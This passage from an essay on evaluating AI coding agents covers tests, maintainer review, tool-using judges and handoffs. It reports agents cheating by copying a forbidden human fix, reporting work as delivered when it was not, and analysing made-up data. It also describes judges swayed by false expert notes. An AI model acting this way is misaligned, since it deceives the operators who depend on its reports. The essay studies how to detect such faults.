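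It is hard to say how much of agents' work stops at each stage. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 50 of 91 unmerged bug fixes by OpenAI's Codex (55%) to failed tests. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes only 21 rejections, 6.9% of its sample, to failed pipelines or tests. Different samples and labels probably explain most of this difference. The counts also don't show whether the same tests had passed on the agent's machine, so we can't use them to estimate how often work passes locally and then fails.

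### Different state or different standard

When a change passes one check and fails the next, the checks may have read different states (a different I(s), in the earlier notation) or applied different standards to the same state (a different g). The forgotten helper file is a difference in state, since the same tests fail on the clean machine. The linter error is a difference in standard, since the code is identical in both places and only the pipeline applies the rule.

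An operator can tell whether the two stages checked different states of the code or applied different standards by changing one thing at a time. If the agent's own tests fail on a clean copy of the pushed commit, the states differ. If the linter also fails in the agent's folder, the standards differ. Both can be true of the same change.

These failures need different fixes. The forgotten file only has to be committed, but an agent that broke a style rule has to learn the rule, and one that wrote a bug the tests missed has to write better code. Only a difference in state can come from misplaced work, so a study that doesn't separate the two explanations can't show how common misplaced work is.

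### Ten Snake games at CircleCI

CircleCI's *We Let an AI Agent Say 'I Passed.' Was It Actually Good?* reports a small experiment on whether code that passes local tests also passes the pipeline. An agent built the game Snake from scratch ten times, with the same model and specification. In five of the runs, the harness fetched the pipeline's results after each push and put them in the agent's prompt. In the other five, the agent never saw them. All ten runs produced a playable game and passed their local tests. The pipeline passed for all five runs in which the agent saw its results and for one of the five in which it did not.

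The failures occurred because the agent wrote text in single quotes, while the project's linter required double quotes. The local tests did not check this style rule. Only one run without access passed, because the agent happened to find the project's command for correcting such faults. In the runs with access, the agent fixed all 12 pipeline failures.

The result suggests that the pipeline applied a different standard, not that it differed from the agent's machine in some important way, as CircleCI implies by placing the problem in the "works on my machine" gap. The linter would have flagged the single quotes in the agent's folder too. An operator who only wanted to play Snake had a working game in all ten cases.

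The perfect score with access is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent would not mark its pull request as ready until the pipeline passed. Those runs took more time and iterations, but they show that an agent can repair this kind of fault once it is told about it. CircleCI suggests putting the linter's rules in the prompt or checking them before each commit, and I think either would have prevented most of the failures with less extra work.

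The company sells pipelines of this kind, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its headline failure rate of 80% comes from four failures in five runs on a toy project with one recurring fault, and the figure is not a useful estimate for other projects.

### Hidden tests and manual review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a more careful comparison in its August 2025 *Research Update*, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis). The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR then ran tests that the developers who made the original changes had written and the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points).

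METR also reviewed one pull request by hand for each of 15 tasks. Four (27%) had passed the hidden tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood. The reviewers looked for five kinds of defect. The counts below are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Defect | Passed the hidden tests (4) | Failed the hidden tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
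| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Every pull request had at least three of the five kinds of problem. In one task, the agent wrote a function for slicing text that may contain emoji. It passed all 26 tests and worked just like the human version, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting errors. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes. The average for all four passing pull requests was 26 minutes, a rough estimate by people who had not written the original changes.

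Most of these defects suggest that the reviewers applied a different standard from the hidden tests, which don't check documentation or formatting. But some may have arisen because the tests and the reviewers examined different versions of the work. METR ran the tests in the agent's working environment, while the reviewers read the agent's submitted pull request. A file that the agent forgot to commit could have helped it pass the tests but would have been missing from the review.

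To reduce the risk that its results would reflect the agent's trouble with Git, METR spent a few hours in total on the agent's instructions, mainly on how to test a solution and submit it through version control. The final prompt specified which branch to create and which branch to open the pull request against. It also included instructions to download the resulting patch and confirm that it contained the intended changes.

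These instructions probably prevented most mismatches, but METR doesn't report whether the tested files and the submitted files were the same. One pull request passed the tests and still had a fault in its core function. Either the tests missed a bug or the submission was missing something, and rerunning the tests on a clean copy of the pull request would have shown which.

### The same patches in front of maintainers

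In March 2026, METR published a larger study that removes most of this ambiguity. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and said whether they would merge them. Judging by the counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

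The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used this as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and the unadjusted scores were about 35 points below. These gaps imply that, on average, the grader passed a little under 60% of the agents' patches and the maintainers would have merged a little under 25%.

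The grader and the maintainers judged the same patches, apart from stray debugging files that METR had removed. The maintainers had no pipeline, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. Misplaced work can't explain the gap between their verdicts, so the gap is good evidence that the maintainers applied a different standard.

Maintainers rejected some patches over code quality, and others because they found that the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. In the second group, the tests were too weak, as they were for the incorrect patches that Yu and colleagues exposed, so the pass was a false positive even if the benchmark is meant to measure only whether code works. A pass for correct but untidy code is a false positive only if the score is meant to predict whether maintainers will merge the patch.

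METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. It tested this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found valid work for one of the issues (3.7%). Dong and colleagues found a rate of 10.7% for computer-use agents, and METR's sample of 27 issues is too small to rule out a rate that high.

METR tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. The study is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they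 were incapable of satisfying a maintainer.

### Newer models and real maintainers

More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote down what a change must satisfy before they would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch breaks a rule that blocks merging, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

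Demanding reviewers still seem to find faults in the best models' work. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The scores are weighted, and any solution that breaks a blocking rule gets zero, so they do not measure the share of patches a maintainer would merge. The standard may also be higher than in daily practice, since in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

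Maintainers can be more lenient than such rubrics. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests in its sample, many of which introduced new linter warnings.

Reviewers can also be stricter with agents than with people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how readily they would accept changes that had already passed the pipeline. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. Some maintainers in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) gave no reason for closing a pull request except that it looked AI-generated, so those rejections are not evidence about the code. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each patch,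 so open prejudice of this kind is unlikely to explain much of the gap METR found.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracked the work that developers kept across five model upgrades in Claude Code and a 19-day suspension of the model Fable 5. Benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points came with no visible increase in the work kept. This could be because developers and benchmarks judge work by different standards, but it could also be because developers give harder tasks to better models or spend the time they save on something else.

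### Correct answers from the wrong records

A check can apply the right standard to the right state and still miss a fault in how the agent reached its answer. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but rests on evidence that the task had ruled out. Suppose the question is whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on 5 March that the customer Acme might leave. An agent finds a report dated 12 March and answers yes. The answer may be right, but Morgan could not have read that report by 5 March. In Flynt's programming example, an agent answers a question about a repository by citing a draft branch that nobody merged.

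In the web shop, the operator might ask whether any code on main still uses an old discount function. The agent finds a use on an abandoned branch and says yes. If code on main happens to use the function too, the answer is correct, and a grader that reads only the answer will pass it. The same method will give a wrong answer once main no longer uses the function.

Flynt's software therefore scores the recorded tool calls as well as the answer:

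S = (wₐ × answer + wₜ × path) × (1 − v)².

Here "path" is a score for how the agent gathered its evidence, wₐ and wₜ are weights, and v is the rate at which its tool calls broke limits on access or time. For questions about what somebody could have known, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with a perfect answer, a path score of 0.5 and a violation rate of 25% would get 0.7 × 0.5625, or about 0.39, while a grader that checked only the answer would give it full marks.

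The paper defines this problem better than it demonstrates it, because all three of its worked examples ended in wrong answers. In one, the agent denied that a page existed without opening it, and two language models given only the question and the response scored the response 0.9 and 0.85. This is a good reason to give judges the tool record, but it doesn't show a right answer from the wrong source. Another example had seven access violations, yet its reported score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty.

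While checking for cheating in its August 2025 work, METR discovered that in several runs the agent had found the original human pull request on GitHub, although the prompt forbade it to look at any code beyond the starting commit. METR excluded those runs. Hidden tests can't detect this, since a copied fix passes them as well as an original one.

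## Graders that search the environment for the work

A test script checks only the locations its developer specified, so a script that tests the main branch misses a fix that the web shop's agent left on another branch. Some evaluators therefore use a language model with tools as the grader. It can list folders, open files, query databases, run code and read the transcript, so it can find the other branch from the agent's commands and test the fix there.

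*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such graders, describes them as a loop. The judge chooses a check, gets a result, adds it to what it knows and repeats this until it gives a verdict. With n for the judge's notes, the loop is

aₜ ~ π(· | nₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  nₜ₊₁ = u(nₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(n_T).

Here aₜ is the check at step t, π is the judge's way of choosing checks, and oₜ is what the tool Ω returns, such as a file's contents. The function u adds the result to the notes, and g turns the final notes into the verdict ŷ. Under the survey's definition, at least one step has to obtain evidence, verify something specific or reassess a judgment in light of another check, so asking several models for an overall score isn't enough.

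The developer of a grading script fixes the inspected state I(s) before the run, but for a judge with tools, I(s) is whatever the judge opens while grading. Two judges can therefore read different parts of the same final state and disagree, even if neither misreads anything.

### When the judge finds too much

A wider search should lower the number of false negatives, but a workspace also contains drafts, abandoned attempts and copies that the operator will never use. Suppose the web shop's agent tries three fixes on three branches and never says which one it recommends. Each has a 30% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A judge that tests one branch passes the run 30% of the time. If the judge passes the run whenever any branch has a correct fix, the rate is

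1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 66%.

In the second case, the judge has given the agent three attempts. The agent is no better at fixing bugs, and the operator still doesn't know which branch to merge.

Documents raise the same problem. If an agent saves a correct draft in a temporary folder and then delivers a version with last month's figures, a judge that finds the draft may pass the run. The draft is some evidence that the agent can do the work, but the operator received outdated figures. A judge that searches widely should record where it found the work and separately assess whether the agent delivered it.

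*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on the safety of computer-use agents, instructs its judge not to fail a run just because the judge "looked in the wrong place" or did not see the agent act. A run passes if it ends in the state the task asked for, even if somebody else did the work. The judge also may not add requirements that the instruction didn't state. These rules sensibly guard against false negatives. An operator may not care who fixed a broken checkout page, but an evaluator measuring the agent does, because the agent would pass even if a colleague fixed the page during the run.

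### Workspace-Bench's single output folder

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, let the harness do the searching and restrict what the judge can open. Their benchmark has 388 office tasks in the simulated workspaces of five employees, with 20,476 files in total. The researchers found that agents often save their results in unpredictable places, so the harness collects them in three ways:

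- The agent has to list the paths of all its files in its final message.
- The agent has to save a copy of every file in one designated folder.
- The harness searches the whole workspace for filenames similar to the expected ones.

The harness then merges the results and removes duplicates. The judge receives the transcript and may open only the task's input files and the folder of candidate output, not the folders with the original task's output or the reference answers. When it assesses the candidate files, it must give more weight to content than to filenames, so a good report with a slightly wrong name can still pass.

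A correct report in an odd folder thus has three chances of reaching the judge. If all three fail, the judge can't search for the report and must mark as failed any criterion it lacks evidence for. *SCOUT* tells its judge not to conclude that the agent failed just because proof that it acted is missing. Tang and colleagues' stricter rule is reasonable if the harness nearly always finds the work, but they don't report how often it does. Barring the judge from searching does prevent it from mistaking a reference answer for the agent's work.

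The candidate folder doesn't keep out drafts, because the agent has to copy its intermediate files there as well as its final ones. Copying can also hide where the agent put the originals. This matters because a quarter of the benchmark's 7,399 criteria cover basic requirements such as file naming, format and storage location. A judge that sees only a copy would have to work out the original location from the transcript.

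### How accurate the judges are

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make judges more accurate. They collected 516 agent runs on 155 tasks, which involved web research, files and databases, or office programs. Except in web research, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge explore it. They compared the judge's verdicts with labels from people, scripts and, for some of the web research, a vote among six models.

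The main measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the judge's passes that are right) and recall R (the share of successful runs that it passes):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With tools, the average F1 across the seven task types rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini.

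The file and database tasks most closely resemble the problem of misplaced work. In each cell, the first figure is without tools and the second is with them.

| Judge and type of task | F1 | Successful runs it failed | Failed runs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 60.3 → 72.6 | 30.5% → 8.6% | 49.8% → 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, databases | 66.3 → 72.7 | 11.3% → 6.4% | 69.8% → 56.6% |
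| GPT-5 mini, files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 34.5% → 25.3% | 42.3% → 38.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 26.2% → 29.1% | 45.9% → 34.6% |

On the file tasks, tools cut DeepSeek's false negatives by more than two thirds, but the model still passed about half of the failed runs. The F1 scores are also less impressive when compared with a judge that passes every run. The error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs and 47 of the 100 database runs succeeded, so such a judge would score 62.0 and 63.9 respectively. GPT-5 mini with tools beat that by only about three points on the database tasks.

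Tools didn't help every model. In a smaller test with four other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. All of these models are well behind the current leaders, so the scores are probably out of date.

A judge can check the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Shi and colleagues attribute 56% of DeepSeek's errors as a judge on file tasks to misreading what a tool returned, 37% to bad reasoning from correct evidence, and about 7% to using the wrong tool or failing to use one.

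In one of these errors, the judge accepted files left in the wrong location. The task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder called `duplicates`, but the agent moved only one copy from each pair. The judge confirmed all seven pairs and considered the correct reading, under which both copies had to move, but decided that the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent". A wider search would not have helped, because the judge already knew where every file was.

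In another case, the judge reached the right conclusion but the recorded verdict was wrong. The agent had to find a particular mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`. It read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge searched for `answer.html`, did not find it, and wrote that the agent "did not create the required file", but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suggest that the judge ran out of its token budget before giving a final verdict, or that the software extracted an earlier, incorrect one. An evaluator can look for this error by comparing each recorded verdict with the last lines of the judge's reasoning.

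### A false note from an expert

A judge's prompt often includes more than the task and the evidence, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a comment is wrong. They ran four tool-using judges on five datasets: the database, file and web research tasks from AJ-Bench, plus Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified.

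Each judge first assessed every run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed each run three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict but gave no evidence. If the judge had passed the run, the note said that an expert had already reviewed it and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the run, the note said that the expert had found all requirements met.

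The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong with the note. The table gives the rates, with the counts of flips and initially correct verdicts in brackets. The bottom row adds up the counts.

| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench databases | 48% (29/61) | 26% (15/57) | 77% (36/47) | 48% (22/46) |
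| AJ-Bench files | 40% (43/107) | 10% (10/97) | 57% (43/76) | 29% (25/86) |
| AJ-Bench web research | 36% (41/113) | 27% (30/110) | 14% (15/107) | 6% (7/109) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% (28/71) | 18% (13/74) | 33% (28/85) | 14% (13/93) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37% (146/395) | 3% (10/393) | 12% (47/392) | 36% (129/357) |
| All five | 38% (287/747) | 11% (78/731) | 24% (169/707) | 28% (196/691) |

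The paper's abstract puts the effect at "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, but four of the twenty cells are higher, at 48%, 48%, 57% and 77%. The 40% roughly matches the highest rate for any judge across all five datasets. The extreme cells are the least precise, because the database tasks supplied only about 50 correct verdicts per judge.

Some flips may be due to chance. Brown and colleagues argue that the note must have caused the changes because it always contradicted the first majority. But a verdict has only two possible values, so any random change would also have agreed with the note. A third set of assessments, again without a note, would have shown how often verdicts change by chance. Chance can't explain rates like 77%, but it matters more for a weaker note, in which somebody admitted to only skimming the run. With that note, 11% of correct verdicts flipped, averaged over judges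 and datasets.

False reports of failure usually misled the judge more often than false reports of success. On the file tasks, they overturned 50% of correct pass verdicts, while false reports of success overturned 18% of correct fail verdicts. On the database tasks, the rates were 61% and 34%. The pattern was the same for web research and Terminal-Bench, and it reversed only on SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer who checks the main branch, finds nothing and tells the judge that the agent failed could therefore lead the judge to reject a fix that it would otherwise have found and accepted.

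The two Claude models had slightly higher flip rates in assessments with more investigation steps, while the other two models had lower rates. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, so difficult runs may have caused both the extra steps and the flips.

Three annotators independently read 97 harmful flips on pass-or-fail verdicts. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to overtrust, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. In one such case, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly added all 200 customer records to a database, but marked the run as failed because the expert had reported failure. The annotators attributed another 18% to searches that stopped too early and 9% to invented evidence or requirements.

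A one-line warning in the prompt reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5% in a test with Sonnet. The line told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. (The 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. That loss is smaller than it seems, since only about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from a better investigation. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it might work less well elsewhere.

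### Nine files in the right folders

In one of the study's examples, about the location of the work, an agent had to sort nine files into three folders by size: under 300 bytes, 300 to 700 bytes, and over 700 bytes. The agent correctly put two files in the first folder, one in the second and six in the third. Without a note, the judge checked the folders and passed the run with a stated confidence of 1.0.

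The researchers then told the judge that an expert had verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed". The judge reread the task, listed the folders, measured each file and again concluded that all nine were in the right place. But it noticed the word "backup" in the working folder's path and began to look for the "actual" test directory.

The judge ran `pwd`, which prints the current folder, and found that the backup folder was the workspace it had been given to inspect. It acknowledged that this was the folder used for the evaluation. But after listing the files again, it decided that the grading script probably checked another folder on the host machine, which the agent had not changed. It failed the run with a confidence of 0.82, citing the expert's claim.

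It was reasonable to ask whether the agent had worked in the wrong copy, and a reviewer who asked that could have helped the developer in *the wrong worktree problem*. But the judge had already answered the question by running `pwd`, and the transcript showed that the agent got the path from a tool that lists the directories it may use. No evidence suggested that the files belonged in a second directory. Because a judge can invent location problems, an evaluator should require it to name the required location and cite where the task specifies it.

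### Twelve rows instead of 300,000 employees

In another example, the note led the judge to stop searching too soon. An agent had to analyse employees' salaries and careers in a company database. The real tables contained 300,024 employees and 240,124 current salaries, but the agent created small tables with 12 rows of made-up data and analysed those instead.

The judge began the same way with and without the note. It listed the database's tables, including the real ones and the agent's, then opened the agent's results and confirmed that they were well formed and followed the classification rules.

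Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and found the difference in scale. It also looked up one real employee, who had held a single job title, and found that the agent's version listed four job titles. After 30 tool calls, it scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness.

When the judge was given a note that an expert had found the work "definitely complete", it made 11 tool calls. It counted the current salaries in `salaries`, a table the agent had created, and got 12. It never queried the real table, `salary`. It noted that the agent seemed to have made up its source data, but called this a minor concern and scored the work 95. Its stated confidence was 0.90 both times.

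These scores measured completeness rather than pass or fail, so the example is not one of the flips in the table. It still shows how a judge with access to everything can make the same mistake as a script with the wrong path. The agent's tables and analysis agreed with each other, and the judge could discover the fault only by opening a table the agent had not used.

### What the transcript adds

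A transcript can help a judge find the work, and it can also show why there is none. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn. When an agent leaves an empty folder for one of these reasons, searching other folders wastes effort.

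Transcripts also help evaluators find faults in the grading. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, tools or grading. In one task, a type error caused the grader to reject correct actions.

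Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of this rise may come from removing difficult tasks, since the researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. But they checked each one by hand and identified a specific fault, which is better evidence that the tasks were faulty than the rise in the average.

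Kirgis and colleagues gave two language models the transcripts, the policy and the expected answers, and compared the tasks the models flagged as faulty with their own review. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. An evaluator can use such a model to decide which failures to reread, but shouldn't let it overturn verdicts by itself.

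The researchers also recommend that the log include what the grader received, its criteria and its decision. For misplaced work, the grader's log is at least as useful as the agent's own record. If the agent's commands show a commit on one branch and the grader's log shows tests on another, an evaluator can find the mismatch without rerunning anything.

However, a transcript can show that the agent wrote something to a place, but not that it is still there. In the Cursor user's case, the agents' transcripts could have recorded every successful edit, but the worktree was almost empty when the user returned. Rebuilding the final state from the transcript, as *AJ-Bench* does, would restore the agent's files but not repeat a deletion by a clean-up program or a change by a colleague, so the judge might find work that the operator no longer has.

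*Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore combines the transcript with a log, kept by the external services, of the requests they received and a snapshot of the environment after the run. For a calendar event, the transcript would show what the agent tried to enter, and the service's log would show whether the request arrived and with which date. A snapshot that included the calendar would show whether the event was still there when the run ended.

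## Checking that work has arrived at a handoff

An agent that takes over a task often starts from a record of what an earlier agent did, and that record can remain even if the work is lost. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, a post by the developer of GZA, a tool that runs coding agents, describes such a case. An agent reached its turn limit while adding a feature. The developer resumed the task, and the second run soon reported success, but a code review then found no changes on the branch.

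GZA gave every task its own worktree and told agents not to commit code until the tests passed. The first agent had done most of the work but had not written the tests, so it had committed nothing. At the time, GZA deleted each worktree when its run ended, even if the run had failed, so the uncommitted work was presumably lost. The second agent received a clean worktree and a to-do list with nearly every step ticked. It put off step 7, ticked step 8 and stopped after seven turns.

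The developer made five changes. When a task fails, GZA now commits whatever work exists and skips any hooks (scripts that could reject the commit). A resumed agent has to compare the branch with the to-do list before it continues. Worktrees stay on disk after a run, in a temporary folder that the operating system eventually empties. Each resumed run gets its own task number, because the second run had overwritten the logs of the first. Finally, a script displays all the runs for a task.

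The first change probably matters most, because it preserves the work. Comparing the branch with the list would only have made the second agent start again. But a commit in GZA no longer implies that the tests passed, so whoever takes over has to run them. The developer gives no figures on how well the changes have worked.

### What agents do with inherited work

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much a record of earlier work helps an agent that already has the files. A Qwen model started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers froze the repository at up to three points per task, such as the first edit or the first test result, which gave 181 handoffs. A second agent then took over with the repository and the task alone, or with the addition of either the first agent's full event log (the raw trace) or notes. Structured notes had fixed fields, such as changed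 files, the latest test result and remaining doubts.

| Second agent | What it received | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
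| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. The raw trace and the structured notes both saved a lot of effort, although the raw trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long as the repository alone did. The gains in solved tasks are less certain. With the raw trace, they were statistically significant for all three models, but with structured notes they were significant only for Devstral. The costs also don't include writing the notes.

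At 61 of the 181 handoffs, the repository already contained a correct fix, and the second agent only had to leave it working. Given only the repository, Devstral broke the fix in 14 cases, Qwen in 7 and Gemma in 3. With structured notes, these counts fell to 4, 3 and 1. An agent that doesn't recognise finished work may therefore break it.

All these agents received the right files, so the study doesn't test whether a successor can find misplaced work. Every prompt also described the handoff details as historical notes and told the agent to check them against the repository. KC and Budathoki still saw agents trust a predecessor's interpretation too much. Because every agent received this instruction, its effect is unknown. The three models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may need less help.

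An agent can also repeat work its predecessor has finished. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated order service in which an earlier agent had already changed a delivery address. Six models continued from either the end of the transcript or a structured record of the same length. In 19 tasks, both versions explicitly described the change as complete. The models repeated it in 2 of 114 continuations with the structured record and in none of 114 with the transcript. Both repeats came from the same task, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

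Across all 386 tasks with tools, the models repeated a successful update in 18 of 2,316 continuations with the structured record and 12 of 2,316 with the transcript, both below 1%. Entering the same address twice does little harm, but a second refund or calendar invitation would be worse. GZA's agent made the opposite mistake because it relied on a record of work that no longer existed. Li and colleagues warn that a false record of completion could make a later model skip necessary work, but they did not test this.

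Records can lose conditions as well as facts. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with an unmet condition, such as sending a document that still lacks the required security approval. A reviewing agent correctly identified the restriction in every case. Another step then wrote the handoff, and a third agent acted on it without seeing the full policy.

| How the restriction reached the next agent | Handoffs | Restriction preserved | Forbidden action |
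|---|---|---|---|
| Passed directly | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Reworded around a deadline | 120 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Reworded as a summary of responsibilities | 120 | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 120 | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps | 72 | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Summarised with its fields kept | 72 | 72.2% | 0% |

The 100% rate was close to guaranteed, because the researchers supplied the restriction in full. They designed the rewordings to put pressure on the restriction and told the acting agent that it need not stop for a mere caveat, so the other rates don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs lose a restriction. But they show that mentioning a condition isn't enough. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document.

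Sun and colleagues reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero by restoring the full restriction to 64 damaged handoffs. Telling the agent to check for authorization instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but the handoffs remained damaged for anyone who used them later.

"The task is finished only when the fix is on main" is a similar condition, and a summary could turn it into "merging is still pending". Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be sensible to keep the required location in its own field and copy it word for word.

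### A procedure for checking delivery

An agent can do real work and still falsely report that it was delivered. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from SWE-chat in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the error. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository. The pull request it was supposed to update came from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository. Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed. A third called the production system "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested an older commit.

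A script that checked only whether the push had succeeded or the server was healthy would have accepted all three reports. The procedure below also checks which version is in each place.

```
# Before the run
artifact = what the operator asked for
place    = where the recipient needs it
test     = how the recipient can tell that it works

# When the agent stops
id   = commit hash, record number or checksum of the artifact
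copy = read(place) from the recipient's position

if the read failed:
    result = "undecided"
else if copy contains the version identified by id:
    if test(copy) passes:
        save a receipt with id, place, time and test result
        result = "delivered"
    else:
        result = "delivered but faulty"
else:
    search the other places for id, then for matching content
    if a copy passes the test:
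        result = "misplaced", with its location
    else if a copy exists:
        result = "unfinished", with its location
    else:
        result = "absent", with the places searched

if result is "delivered":
    mark the task done and allow clean-up
else:
    keep all branches, folders, records and logs
```

The operator should decide before the run where the work should arrive and how to test it, because anyone who decides afterwards may fit these choices to what the agent did. An identifier, such as a checksum, ties the test to one version of the work. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A checksum would have exposed the mismatch.

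Checking from the recipient's position means using a fresh copy or the recipient's own account, because the agent's machine may contain files and permissions that the recipient lacks. METR's instruction to download the submitted patch and confirm its contents was a simple version of this check. If the read fails because of a network error, the result is "undecided", since the work may well be there.

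The acceptance test has to use the artifact. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature worked end to end. When the developer tried the feature, it gave an error about a missing database column. Trying to save one record would have revealed the fault.

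In the table, the procedure is applied to the web shop's bug fix and to a meeting.

| Step | Checkout fix | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and place | Corrected code on main at the hosting site | A meeting in the operator's calendar |
| Identifier | Hash of the commit with the fix | Number that the calendar service gave the event |
| Read | Clone the repository from the hosting site into an empty folder | Open the calendar through the operator's account |
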